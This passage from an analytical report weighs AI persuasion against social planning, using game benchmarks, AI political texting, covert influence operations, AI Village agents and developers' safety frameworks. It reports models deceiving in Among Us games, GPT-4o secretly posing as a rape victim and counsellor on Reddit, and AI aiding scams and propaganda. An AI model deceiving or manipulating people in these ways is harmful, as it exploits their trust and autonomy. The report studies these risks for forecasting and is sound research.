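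Players who had information about their team also did worse than those who didn't. In MindGames, by contrast, o3 made good use of information about a single target. Information about a group may be harder to use, but the difference could also come from the models or the rules.

Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, tested 21 models in more than 8,700 games of Among Us, in which impostors secretly kill crewmates. In meetings, the players discuss who the impostors might be and vote to eject a suspect. At set points in each meeting, Mirakhor asked the players what they believed. Their answers show how well an impostor deceived the others, separately from whether it won.

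When different models played each other, those that did better as crewmates were also better at detecting impostors (correlation 0.81). Success as an impostor correlated only weakly with deception (0.22) and more strongly with staying alive (0.47), though staying alive accounts for only about 22% of the variation. With 20 models in this comparison, the true correlation with deception could be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.60, so deception may matter more than it appears to.

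Someone who looked only at wins might therefore mistake a good survivor for a good deceiver. Larger open models were better at detecting impostors but no better at deception. *Among Them* (2025) also found, in 640 games between eight models, that larger or more talkative models weren't necessarily better deceivers. These results make it less likely that all social skills rise with general capability.

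Crewmates were also 21.6 percentage points less accurate at choosing whom to eject when no rules divided the debate into stages, even though the models were no less able to argue. A committee chair could therefore affect the outcome without making any arguments, by controlling how members discuss a proposal or the order of votes.

### The same models on two tasks

None of these benchmarks tests its models' ability to persuade people, though another study may have scored the same models on both persuasion and planning. We also can't simply combine published results, because the sets of models hardly overlap. For example, none of Sadab and colleagues' 15 models is among the eight in the main CoffeeBench results.

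The closest substitute is *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a test by a team mostly from the Chinese company Alibaba. In it, 18 models ran online shops for a simulated year, starting with ¥100,000. The models chose products, negotiated with suppliers, set prices and handled orders, and about a quarter of the suppliers tried to cheat them. The paper reports each model's bargaining score and its assets at the end of the year. A model would score 1 for bargaining if it always bought at the lowest price the supplier would accept, and 0.5 if it accepted every opening offer.

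| Model | Bargaining score | Assets at year end | Rank by assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.811 | ¥259,000 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.777 | ¥190,000 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.772 | ¥805,000 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 0.713 | ¥416,000 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.700 | ¥702,000 | 3 |
| GLM 5.2 (high effort) | 0.693 | ¥301,000 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.672 | ¥1,431,000 | 1 |

These are the seven best bargainers. Across all 18 models, the published averages give a rank correlation of about 0.68 between bargaining and assets. The correlation is only about 0.22 among the nine models with the most assets, compared with 0.65 among the other nine. That would make sense if competent bargaining is necessary but not sufficient for success, although nine models are too few to be confident.

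Some link between bargaining and profit is inevitable, since buying stock cheaply increases profit. Bargaining is also only part of persuasion, and this test leaves out nearly everything that depends on wording. Fixed rules determine what each supplier will accept, and a language model only puts the decisions into words, so charm doesn't work on the suppliers, just as it doesn't work on the MindGames bot.

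The models that got the best deals didn't always make the most money. GPT-5.6 Sol made the most even though 18% of its spending on stock went to dishonest suppliers, compared with 0.12% for Claude Opus 4.7. Sixteen of the 18 models showed no clear sign of negotiating lower prices over the year when they bought the same item again from the same honest supplier. A good organiser should learn more than this from dealing with the same person repeatedly.

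### Removing general capability

General capability could produce much of a correlation like the one between bargaining and assets. To check, researchers can calculate a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two scores would be related among models with equal general capability. If *a* is the correlation between persuasion and planning, *b* the correlation between persuasion and general capability, and *c* the correlation between planning and general capability, the partial correlation is

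(*a* − *bc*) ÷ √[(1 − *b*²)(1 − *c*²)]

Suppose that *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.7 and *c* is 0.8. General capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 between persuasion and planning. Subtracting this from *a* leaves 0.04, and dividing by √(0.51 × 0.36), or about 0.43, gives a partial correlation of 0.09. Once we knew a model's general capability, its persuasion score would therefore add almost nothing to our prediction of its planning score, despite the correlation of 0.6 between the two.

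With the same values for *b* and *c*, a correlation of 0.68 would fall to about 0.28 after controlling for general capability. This is only an illustration for the online shops, because Fan and colleagues' results don't include a separate measure of general capability.

Small samples make the calculation hard to use. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for the correlations in the first example, assuming each model is an independent observation.

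| Number of models | Interval for a correlation of 0.6 | Interval for a partial correlation of 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 | −0.61 to 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.21 to 0.82 | −0.38 to 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 | −0.19 to 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 | −0.11 to 0.29 |

Ten models are too few to tell whether skill at persuasion predicts skill at planning strongly, not at all, or even negatively. An 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of 0.3 would require about 86 models, and the group games have between 8 and 21.

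Fan and colleagues' 18 entries provide less evidence than 18 independent models would, because models from one company are often related. The entries include three versions of Claude Opus, and GLM 5.2 appears twice with different settings.

An imperfect measure of general capability causes a different problem. Suppose *a* is 0.56 and general capability fully explains the link between persuasion and planning, so the true partial correlation is zero. If researchers measure general capability with a test that correlates with it at only 0.8, they will find values of 0.56 for *b* and 0.64 for *c*, and the formula will give 0.32. They might conclude that something else also links persuasion and planning, when they have only failed to remove all of the effect of general capability. Testing more models won't correct this error, so they should measure general capability with a broad set of benchmarks.

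Random error in the persuasion and planning scores usually has the opposite effect and hides a real link. Repeating both tests would reduce this error. Repetition is especially important for planning, since three CoffeeBench runs with the same model can give quite different profits.

### Training models to persuade

Training a model to persuade and then testing its planning avoids much of this difficulty, because it compares the model with an earlier version of itself.

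Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, did the first half of such an experiment. They used reinforcement learning to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to persuade a larger Llama model to support a claim. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different responses and learns from the rewards they receive. Here, the reward depended on how far the larger model's position moved on a seven-point scale, which ran from strong opposition to strong support.

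In three-round conversations, training increased the average movement from 0.21 to 0.38 points. Average movement also rose with two persuadees that the model had not trained against, from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 points with Mistral-7B and from 0.80 to 0.87 with Qwen2.5-7B. So the model had learned something more general than how to exploit one persuadee.

The choice of persuadee still mattered more than the training. Even before training, the model moved Mistral-7B more than three times as far as it moved Llama after training. Stronger persuaders also remained well ahead of the trained model. DeepSeek-R1, for example, moved the same Llama persuadee by 1.27 points.

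Cheng and You describe tests of persuasion only, so they don't show whether the trained model became better at negotiating or working with a group. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, give the persuader a reward after every turn, calculated from the probabilities that a simulated persuadee assigns to answers about its own state of mind. This could help a model learn which move in a conversation worked, but their analysis of how far the skill generalises concerns other persuadee models. An organiser also can't observe the treasurer's thinking this directly.

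Sadab and colleagues tested a persuasion-trained model in another role, and it did poorly. They trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 8,000 persuasive conversations, in which the assistant was always the persuader. When the model then played a holder in the fundraising game, it gave away 84% of its money, up from 12% before training.

It barely improved as a requester. Its average takings rose from $9 to $20, but technical failures had ended half of the original model's games as requester on the first turn. The original model collected about $18 in the other half, so those failures account for most of the apparent improvement.

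This is the most direct evidence here on whether persuasion training helps with another social task, and it suggests that the training hurts. The evidence is limited to one small model and one set of conversations. Sadab and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on similar conversations that included refusals, so they can't tell whether persuasion practice itself caused the decline or whether the model lost its ability to refuse. They also ran the original and trained versions on different systems.

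Such damage seems avoidable, for two reasons. The model learned by imitating a persuader, whereas Cheng and You's model learned from the results of its own attempts, a method that might leave its other habits more intact. Sadab and colleagues also trained a separate small model on 842 turns from holders that had kept all their money, and its losses fell from 95% to 1%.

A useful next experiment would put Cheng and You's model in one seat of the six-party negotiation, before and after training, and leave the other five players unchanged. Researchers should record the value of the model's deals as well as their number, because the number alone would make the training look successful even if the model persuaded more parties to agree but accepted worse terms for itself.

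## Whether persuasion in experiments becomes influence outside them

The rules of a negotiation game require the other players to respond, but voters can ignore a campaign's text message, and nearly all of them do. Several campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections used AI to talk with people who had not agreed to listen, whereas participants in persuasion experiments almost always have.

### Text conversations with voters

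CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, published a few days before the election, describes how campaigns use language models to text voters. A campaign gives a model approved material and instructions for talking to voters. It can then use the model to hold thousands of text conversations a day, record what people care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used one despite being "personally pretty against AI", because he thought it would help voters feel listened to.

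Citing the CBS report, Tadepalli describes one campaign whose chatbot got replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Of those who replied, 10–20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

Before a Wisconsin Supreme Court election in April 2026, Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million voters identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 of them (about 0.9%) replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

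Companies that sell the technology give higher numbers. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) quotes Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, which specialises in AI texting. It reports a response rate of 5–10%, but Santalucia also says that 2.5 million texts led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1%. Both figures can be true if the company sent each person roughly four to 12 texts.

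Voters probably weren't avoiding AI in particular. CMOtech reports that the makers of another product claim a peak response rate of 4.77%, which they call nearly five times the industry standard for political mobilisation. The usual rate must therefore be about 1%. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told Javaid that a human almost always writes and sends the first text and the AI takes over when somebody answers, so most of the messages that people ignored weren't written by AI.

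These systems could also support a simple kind of planning. The same product adds each conversation to the voter's file, so a campaign can group voters by what they have said and decide what to send them next. What one voter says can then affect what another receives. But the AI only supplies the notes, and campaigns and their agencies make those decisions.

### What a low response rate does to a large effect

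In the experimental political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues later followed up, AI moved people's agreement with a policy by 12.9 points. If 1.7% of the voters contacted reply and shift by the same amount, the average shift across everyone contacted is 0.017 × 12.9, or about 0.22 points.

| Campaign or product | Share who replied | Average shift across everyone contacted (points) |
|---|---|---|
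| Wisconsin court election | About 0.9% | 0.12 |
| Vector Political | 0.8% to 1.2% of texts | 0.10 to 0.15 |
| The campaign that Tadepalli cites | 1.7% | 0.22 |
| The 4.77% peak that CMOtech reports | 4.77% | 0.62 |
| An experiment in which everybody takes part | 100% | 12.9 |

The calculation assumes that voters who reply are as persuadable as paid participants and talk for as long. Many probably send one message and stop. If the 10–20% of repliers who stay for an hour move by 12.9 points and the rest don't move at all, the average falls to between 0.02 and 0.04 points.

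It also assumes that the text has no effect on people who don't answer. A voter in Cleveland told Javaid that getting up to five political texts a day made her "super, super annoyed". If the text lowered support for the policy by just 0.22 points among people who ignored it, the campaign would gain nothing. On the other hand, voters who changed their minds might persuade their families, which the calculation also leaves out.

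It also doesn't account for the effect fading over time. If 1.7% of people respond and the effect is the 1.9 points that remained at Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, the average effect is only 0.03 points.

Doubling the response rate would help a campaign as much as doubling the effect of each conversation, but the response rate has far more room to improve, since it could in principle rise almost sixtyfold. At this response rate, AI's 4.6-point lead over champion debaters shrinks to 0.08 points, so a campaign would gain more from reaching another 1% of voters than from finding a more persuasive model.

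Low cost makes up for some of this. In one campaign, the Wisconsin assistant got replies from about as many people as a professional canvasser in Hackenburg and colleagues' study had typically talked to in a career. A shift of a fifth of a point could also decide a very close vote, although a change in agreement does not necessarily produce an equal change in votes.

Such a small shift would be hard to detect directly. Suppose opinions on a policy have a standard deviation of 30 points. Researchers who wanted an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.22 points would have to survey about 290,000 people who got the texts and as many who didn't. Surveying everyone beforehand as well would help, but even if the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.8, the researchers would need about 105,000 people in each group. The lack of a visible effect from these campaigns is therefore weak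 evidence that the conversations didn't work.

### What an election result can show

Tadepalli looks for AI's influence in the election results instead. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the midterms, and about 90% of that came from Republicans. Tadepalli argues that if the ads had changed many minds, Republicans should have gained from a late swing that the polls partly missed. But the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

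This is reasonable evidence against a very large effect, but it is much less informative about a small one. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, including who votes and who agrees to answer a pollster. Republicans might have done even worse without the ads. We couldn't detect a shift of a fifth of a point when the error was four points, so we would expect this result even if every conversation worked as well as it does in an experiment.

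The spending was also mostly on ads, which differ from what the experiments tested. Viewers can't ask an ad a question, and AI may not have chosen the argument in an ad it generated. Tadepalli reports that the campaigns themselves acknowledged the ads weren't very effective, which is more direct evidence but has the same limitation.

The Wisconsin election shows that results can also mislead in the other direction. Taylor, whom the AI assistant was promoting, won easily. The assistant had texted more than a million people in the state, but about 10,000 replies could hardly have produced such a large margin.

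### Operations that reach people without persuading them

Tadepalli's other main evidence comes from covert influence operations, in which governments or hired firms spread political messages while hiding who is behind them. OpenAI publishes reports on groups it catches using ChatGPT for this, and rates their spread on the Breakout Scale. As Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* explains, a 1 means that an operation stayed within one community or platform, and a 6 means that it triggered a policy response, violence or some other concrete action. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report scored above 2. According to Tadepalli, many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

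OpenAI's reports from 2026 are less reassuring because some operations reached a wider public, including two in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and one in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). In October, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation in Latin America that OpenAI called Dark Clark. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it 5, its highest rating for any operation it has disrupted. Posts from Chinese campaigns against American data centres and tariffs still got little or no response, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

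| Operation | Main use of ChatGPT | How it tried to reach people | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaign on technology and tariffs | Short comments and cartoons | Fake accounts on X | 1 |
| International Burke Institute (Russian operators) | Posts promoting the institute | A website of mostly copied research, and Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
| Trolling Stone (defence of an alleged cult leader) | Articles and comments | Regional news sites in Argentina | Low 4 |
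| No Bell (pro-Russian articles about Africa) | Articles and posts | African news sites, often under the name of an academic who doesn't seem to exist | Low 4 |
| Dark Clark (Russian operators in Latin America) | Internal reports | A front research centre with local staff | 5 |

Better writing doesn't explain these differences. Another Russian operation in the February report posted comments that ChatGPT had written in a single batch. Some got tens of thousands of views and others almost none. OpenAI thinks the main reason was the popularity of the accounts that posted them. Trolling Stone's Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, while its articles earned a much higher rating because news sites published them.

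Dark Clark depended on people even more. Its operators set up the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America, and controlled it through an invented woman called Mia Clark. They recruited local researchers, and Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that these researchers apparently worked in good faith, without knowing about the Russian connection. Much of what the centre published was the researchers' own work. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, but also to create fake leaked documents.

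Getting several people to play their parts without knowing the purpose is strategic social planning, and in this case humans did it. The operation that spread furthest also used AI the least to write for the public. This fits the view that attention and standing matter more than persuasive skill, but it also shows that a planner can create that attention and standing.

OpenAI's safety training may be part of the reason people did the planning. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan an operation against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user's later status reports suggested that the operation went ahead without the model's help, as part of a programme with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Because the model refused, the case isn't evidence of how good its plan would have been.

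The ratings should be read with caution. OpenAI can only report operations that used its models and that it caught, and the best-hidden ones may also be the most successful. The Breakout Scale measures how far a message travels, so an article that appears on a news site gets a 4 even if no reader believes it. OpenAI also relies partly on operators' reports to their superiors, which the operators have a reason to exaggerate.

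### People who did listen

Once people start talking to an AI, it can change even views they care about. A study in *Nature* (2025) tested this before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American part, the researchers randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that after about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. Simon adds that the conversations changed people's preferences more than traditional video ads do.

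This weakens Tadepalli's suggestion that experiments work because participants don't hold their views strongly, since few Americans were indifferent between those two candidates. But it doesn't show that campaigns could get voters to talk to a chatbot, because the participants had signed up for a study and knew they would be talking to an AI. The Spokesman-Review says that the challenge for campaigns will be getting sceptical voters to do so. If 1.7% of the voters a campaign contacted talked to the chatbot, a 3.9-point shift among them would average 0.07 points across everyone contacted.

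Some changes in belief also last. Linch cites Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), who found that conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% and that the reduction lasted at least two months. The effects Hackenburg and colleagues found on political opinions mostly faded, perhaps because they waited longer before asking again, or perhaps because people keep hearing arguments on both sides of a policy, while someone who believes a conspiracy theory may never have heard a detailed answer to it. The conspiracy study had no human persuaders, so it doesn't show whether a well-informed person would have done as well.

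In the most realistic test, which is also the least defensible, researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to comment in discussions on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. According to Linch, its accounts ranked at the 98th percentile for changing minds compared with real users. GPT-4o had reached only about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's test, where contractors rated written arguments of the same kind.

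The forum's members didn't know they were in an experiment or arguing with a machine, so they couldn't consent to either. The AI also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. People who had been abused might have confided in it or taken its advice. The researchers scrapped the study after a backlash.

Linch agrees that the study was unethical but thinks this makes it more informative, because people who use AI for harmful persuasion won't follow research ethics either. That seems right about lying. A false identity gave the AI a kind of authority that a chatbot in an ordinary experiment lacks, which may be why it did so much better than in OpenAI's test. But the two tests also measured different things, since an argument can impress a contractor without changing anyone's mind.

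The study provides much less evidence about reach, because people who post on r/ChangeMyView are asking for replies. The AI was also competing with ordinary users, most of whom aren't professional persuaders. GPT-4o could influence people who didn't know they were in a study, but those people wanted to hear the other side.

### Agents that organise people

All of this evidence concerns one conversation or message at a time, or people who planned a campaign and used AI for parts of it. There is much less evidence on what AI agents do when they plan how to reach a goal themselves. The AI Village, a project run by AI Digest, is a useful exception. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes four agents that ran mostly on their own for two hours a day. Each had a computer and internet access, and they shared a group chat that visitors could join.

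The agents first raised $2,000 for charity. They then decided to write an interactive story and organise a 100-person event to celebrate it. People turned up, read the story, voted on what should happen next and ate pizza.

Bringing strangers together in one place is a social outcome that nobody could have achieved in a single conversation. But people outside the team influenced the plan considerably. The agents had originally wanted only to write the story. AI Digest's staff gently told them that this was a bit underwhelming for a group of frontier models, and someone on Twitter suggested an event. The guests also had little reason to refuse. An event like this needs somebody to coordinate people who are already interested, whereas passing the dog bylaw takes five votes from a committee that includes opponents.

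A later fundraiser was less successful, at least early on. To mark the Village's first anniversary in 2026, a newer group of agents raised money for Doctors Without Borders. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase* lists what they made, including a 29-page website, two YouTube videos, two games, guides to getting employers to match donations, and a poem to be released when donations reached $500. One of the agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reported a total of $320 from 12 people in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*.

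The project's human organisers had strictly forbidden the agents from unsolicited outreach. The agents could publish material and answer people who contacted them, but they couldn't write first to likely donors. The low total is therefore weak evidence of how well they would have chosen whom to ask.

The agents caused other problems themselves. GPT-5.4 assumed it couldn't set up a YouTube channel until a supporter called Minuteandone told it that it could. The same supporter noticed that links in the video descriptions didn't work properly and that a tool for writing thank-you letters was misleading, and suggested making a game. The agents fixed each problem once they knew about it. Like o1-preview in MindGames, they had the ability but needed a prompt to use it. An agent can be very productive and still be a poor organiser if it needs a supporter to point out what it has missed.

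Criminals have got more out of AI by using it within operations that people designed. In its February report, OpenAI describes a romance scam, very likely based in Cambodia, that it believes was defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers paid for social media ads aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist answered those who clicked, then sent them to Telegram, where workers and automated accounts continued the conversation. Later, a "mentor" used ChatGPT to write messages that pressed victims for larger and larger payments.

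Judging by their own records, the scammers were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI couldn't confirm this. AI persuasion can work outside experiments. But people chose the audience, paid for its attention, divided the staff into departments and decided when to pass a victim to someone else. The victims also acted separately, so the scammers never had to get them to cooperate with each other.

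### Missing skill or missing opportunity

In most of these cases, AI had no chance to show whether it could win people's attention. Campaign staff decided to use text messages and usually wrote the first one. The Village's organisers prohibited the agents from contacting strangers. The law can also restrict an AI's choices. Javaid reports that campaigns in North Dakota and California must disclose in their first message if the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant.

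People may also object to AI persuasion even when the AI is good at it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most experiments force people to see the message and don't ask whether they consider this kind of contact legitimate. They ran a preregistered experiment on that question in the United States and Britain. Their subtitle refers to "Persuasion and AI Penalties", so a campaign might lose goodwill both for trying to persuade voters and for using AI to do it.

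A good organiser, however, looks for a better channel when the current one works badly. Jessica Alter, who co-founded a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told Javaid that campaigns should use AI to find new ways of reaching people instead of trying to "rescue channels that people already hate". The people behind the romance scam and Dark Clark did this by buying ads for a narrow audience and by recruiting researchers whom others had no reason to distrust. Those choices were skilled, even though they served bad ends. An AI with the same freedom would be planning badly if it kept sending texts that 98% of people ignored.

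Linch estimates, with moderate uncertainty, that AI is still below the median professional at persuasion in the broad sense. Linch bases this more on AI's small visible impact on the world than on experiments. The broad sense includes capturing attention, so low reach is a reason to rate AI lower. But if AI has had little impact mainly because people chose its channels and limited whom it could contact, the estimate could be about right for AI's current influence and too low for its ability.

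The difference matters because an AI's opportunity to influence people can change without any improvement in the model. For example, a single decision could lift the Village's rule on outreach. Tadepalli deliberately excludes another case, an AI that controls a platform and manipulates its recommendations. Such an AI would already have people's attention, so we couldn't use the 1.7% response rate to estimate how many people it could influence.

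## How a forecast should divide social capability

A forecaster who had given the AI Village's agents a single score for social skill would have to revise the whole score if the organisers let the agents write to strangers. If the forecaster had scored access separately, only that score would have to change. But each extra score needs its own measurement, and most of the measurements we have are poor.

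### What three schemes would have predicted

The simplest scheme gives each model one social score. Linch does this with four tiers: the median human, the median professional doing their own job, the best humans, and superhuman persuasion. The second tier includes salespeople, writers and diplomats, so an AI that outsells a salesperson but negotiates worse than a diplomat has no obvious place on the scale.

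A two-part scheme combines a persuasion score with a general planning score from long tasks that involve no people. A six-part scheme has separate scores for reach and trust, reading people, effect in conversation, choosing whom to approach and when, maintaining agreements over time, and willingness to try.

We can compare the schemes by asking what each would have led a forecaster to expect in cases where we know the result.

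| What happened | One social score | Persuasion plus general planning | Six parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero won 20 of 24 Diplomacy games, though it persuaded people only half as often as they persuaded each other | Wrong, since a weak persuader should lose | Right, since strong planning can make up for weak persuasion | Right |
| o3 persuaded people at least as well as humans did, but won only 6% of hidden games against a bot that volunteered nothing | Wrong | Probably wrong, since eight short messages need little planning | Right, but only if somebody had tested how well o3 finds out what people want |
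| Bargaining skill and profit went together across 18 AI shopkeepers, but much less so among the richest nine | Right overall, wrong about the leaders | Right | Right |
| A campaign's chatbot got replies from 1.7% of the voters it texted | Too optimistic, if the score comes from experiments | Too optimistic | Right, if the forecaster knew typical reply rates |

The six-part scheme does best, but it has an unfair advantage because having more scores makes it easier to fit results after the fact. If a researcher used six scores of pure noise to explain the profits of 18 models, the scores would, on average, appear to account for 6/17 of the variation, or about 35%. A single noise score would appear to account for about 6%. The six-part scheme therefore needs to be tested on models that weren't used to fit it, and nobody has done that.

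### How to measure each part

| Part | Best present measure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reach and trust | Reply rates in text campaigns, about 1–2% | Agents that choose their own channel, and a measure of trust over weeks |
| Reading people | Success in the hidden version of MindGames | Results for models released in 2026, and targets who are evasive or lie |
| Effect in conversation | Randomised conversations, compared with a neutral chat | Repeated conversations with the same person |
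| Choosing whom to approach and when | Profit in CoffeeBench, where a model deals with several firms at once | A score that leaves out pricing and other business skills |
| Holding agreements together over time | The share of promises that players keep in full-press Diplomacy | Human partners, secret ballots and rival offers |
| Willingness to try | The Attempt to Persuade Eval | Whether an agent starts conversations itself and keeps going for weeks |

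Only effect in conversation has a good measure, and even there a forecaster should average several tests.

Reach depends more on the situation than on the model. An agent that writes to the committee from the resident's own email account will get more replies than one that texts strangers, even if both run the same model. Forecasters should therefore estimate reach for each case instead of giving a model a fixed score. The model's own contribution is how much it can expand the access it starts with, for example by finding someone who will introduce it.

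Moore and colleagues treat any success above chance in the hidden game as a sign of planning theory of mind. That standard is sensible for deciding whether a model can read people at all, but a forecaster needs to know how well it can. It would also help to record whether the model asked the right questions, separately from whether it won, because failing to ask is easier to fix than failing to use the answers.

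A cleaner test of choosing whom to approach would be easy to build. Software could fix the effect of every conversation in advance, as in the school-board example, so the agent would decide only how to use its three conversations. Its score would be the share of the possible gain it achieved. An agent that used two of the three on members who had already made up their minds would score about a third.

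The share of promises kept is a weak measure of how well an agent holds agreements together, because Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept very different shares but got similar game scores. A better measure would be the number of members who promised the agent their vote and then voted that way. The test should also let members make demands of the agent, because the small model that gave away 84% of its money after training on persuasive conversations might win many promises by conceding far too much.

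Google DeepMind (2026) measures skill and willingness to manipulate separately, as efficacy (how well an attempt works) and propensity (how readily a model makes one). It randomly assigned participants to a baseline without AI, an AI explicitly told to steer them, or an AI without that instruction. It then measured their attitudes again and gave them a chance to act. Comparing the two AI conditions can show how much of a model's influence depends on somebody asking for it. A campaign to persuade a committee also needs an agent that writes to the treasurer again after getting no answer, which a test of a single conversation can't measure.

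### How the parts compare with older lists

Bostrom's list of superpowers resembles the two-part scheme. It puts modelling people and persuading them together under "social manipulation", and planning for distant goals under "strategizing". Bostrom was asking what a system far beyond human level could do, and such a system would presumably be good at both modelling and persuading people. The list is less useful for current models, which can be good at persuading people but bad at finding out what they want.

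Organisational psychologists have a list closer to the six parts and have tested it on people. Ferris, Treadway and colleagues (2005), in *Development and Validation of the Political Skill Inventory*, examined a questionnaire that measures how well people understand and influence others at work. *The Moderating Effect of Employee Political Skill* describes four dimensions of political skill: social astuteness (sensitivity to social cues), interpersonal influence (adapting one's behaviour to those cues), networking ability (building useful contacts) and apparent sincerity (seeming genuine).

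| Dimension of political skill | Closest of the six parts |
|---|---|
| Social astuteness | Reading people |
| Interpersonal influence | Effect in conversation |
| Networking ability | Reach, and choosing whom to approach |
| Apparent sincerity | Trust |
| None | Holding agreements together over time |
| None | Willingness to try |

Ferris and colleagues found a consistent set of dimensions of political skill across seven samples. People with more political skill also tended to score higher on emotional intelligence, political savvy and self-monitoring (adjusting one's behaviour to suit the situation).

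This doesn't settle whether one score would do, because the four dimensions are related to each other. In *Political skill construct and criterion-related validation*, Ferris, Blickle and colleagues note that earlier evidence for four dimensions came only from people's ratings of themselves. They also set out to test whether a single broader factor lies behind all four. The dimensions could be distinct and still share such a factor, just as mathematics and coding are different subjects even though models good at one tend to be good at the other.

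The better argument for separate scores is that different outcomes seem to depend on different dimensions. *Career success implications of political skill* examined 191 employees in a wide range of occupations and found that political skill was associated with four of five career outcomes, with networking ability dominating those relationships. But in a study of 199 middle and senior managers, Snell found that interpersonal influence and image management were the important predictors of managers' effectiveness. Averaging all the dimensions into one score would have hidden this difference. However, Snell used five dimensions instead of four, so some of the disagreement may come from the questionnaires.

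Snell also found that adding a measure of political skill to measures of more traditional managerial skills improved predictions of managers' effectiveness. This is the human version of testing whether a social score improves predictions based on general capability.

We can't assume the same is true of language models. A model that filled in the questionnaire would only be describing itself, perhaps by imitating how a confident manager would answer. People also build their networks over a career, while an agent may start each job without any contacts.

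### How AI developers treat persuasion and manipulation

AI developers also have to decide how to divide social capability, because their safety frameworks list which abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. The main frameworks differ on where persuasion belongs.

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the company's main system for tracking severe risks. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. To be tracked, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI didn't say which of these criteria persuasion had failed to meet, but a campaign that changes opinions over months would be hard to classify as instantaneous or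 irremediable. The same update made "long-range autonomy" a subject for research. OpenAI therefore considered persuasion and long-term planning separately, and had no category for an agent that combines them.

A year later, OpenAI brought manipulation back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European legal requirements. The framework defines harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including election interference and other coordinated campaigns. It describes three levels of capability for each of the other risks it covers, such as cyberattacks, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand.

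When OpenAI (2026) published the document, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. OpenAI has since announced a revision of that framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but the announcement is about cybersecurity, monitoring and alignment and doesn't mention persuasion.

OpenAI's preference for monitoring makes sense if reach matters most, because a laboratory test can't show whether the public will pay attention. But monitoring can only detect a campaign that has already started, so it does little to help a forecaster predict what the next model will be able to do.

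Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a capability level for harmful manipulation, which it calls exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, enough to cause severe harm. The changes must occur "over the course of interactions with the model", so the definition fits one-shot persuasion repeated many times. It fits less well with an agent that wins a vote by choosing the right messenger, because most of the people the agent influences never talk to it. Google recommends only moderate security for models at this level, partly because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to be able to defend itself.

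Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for persuasion. It treats manipulation mainly as something a model might be inclined to do. Where people rely heavily on AI systems in sensitive settings, it suggests that the case for safety should include evidence that the models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes, which, according to Anthropic (2026), covers harmful manipulation and uses capability tiers.

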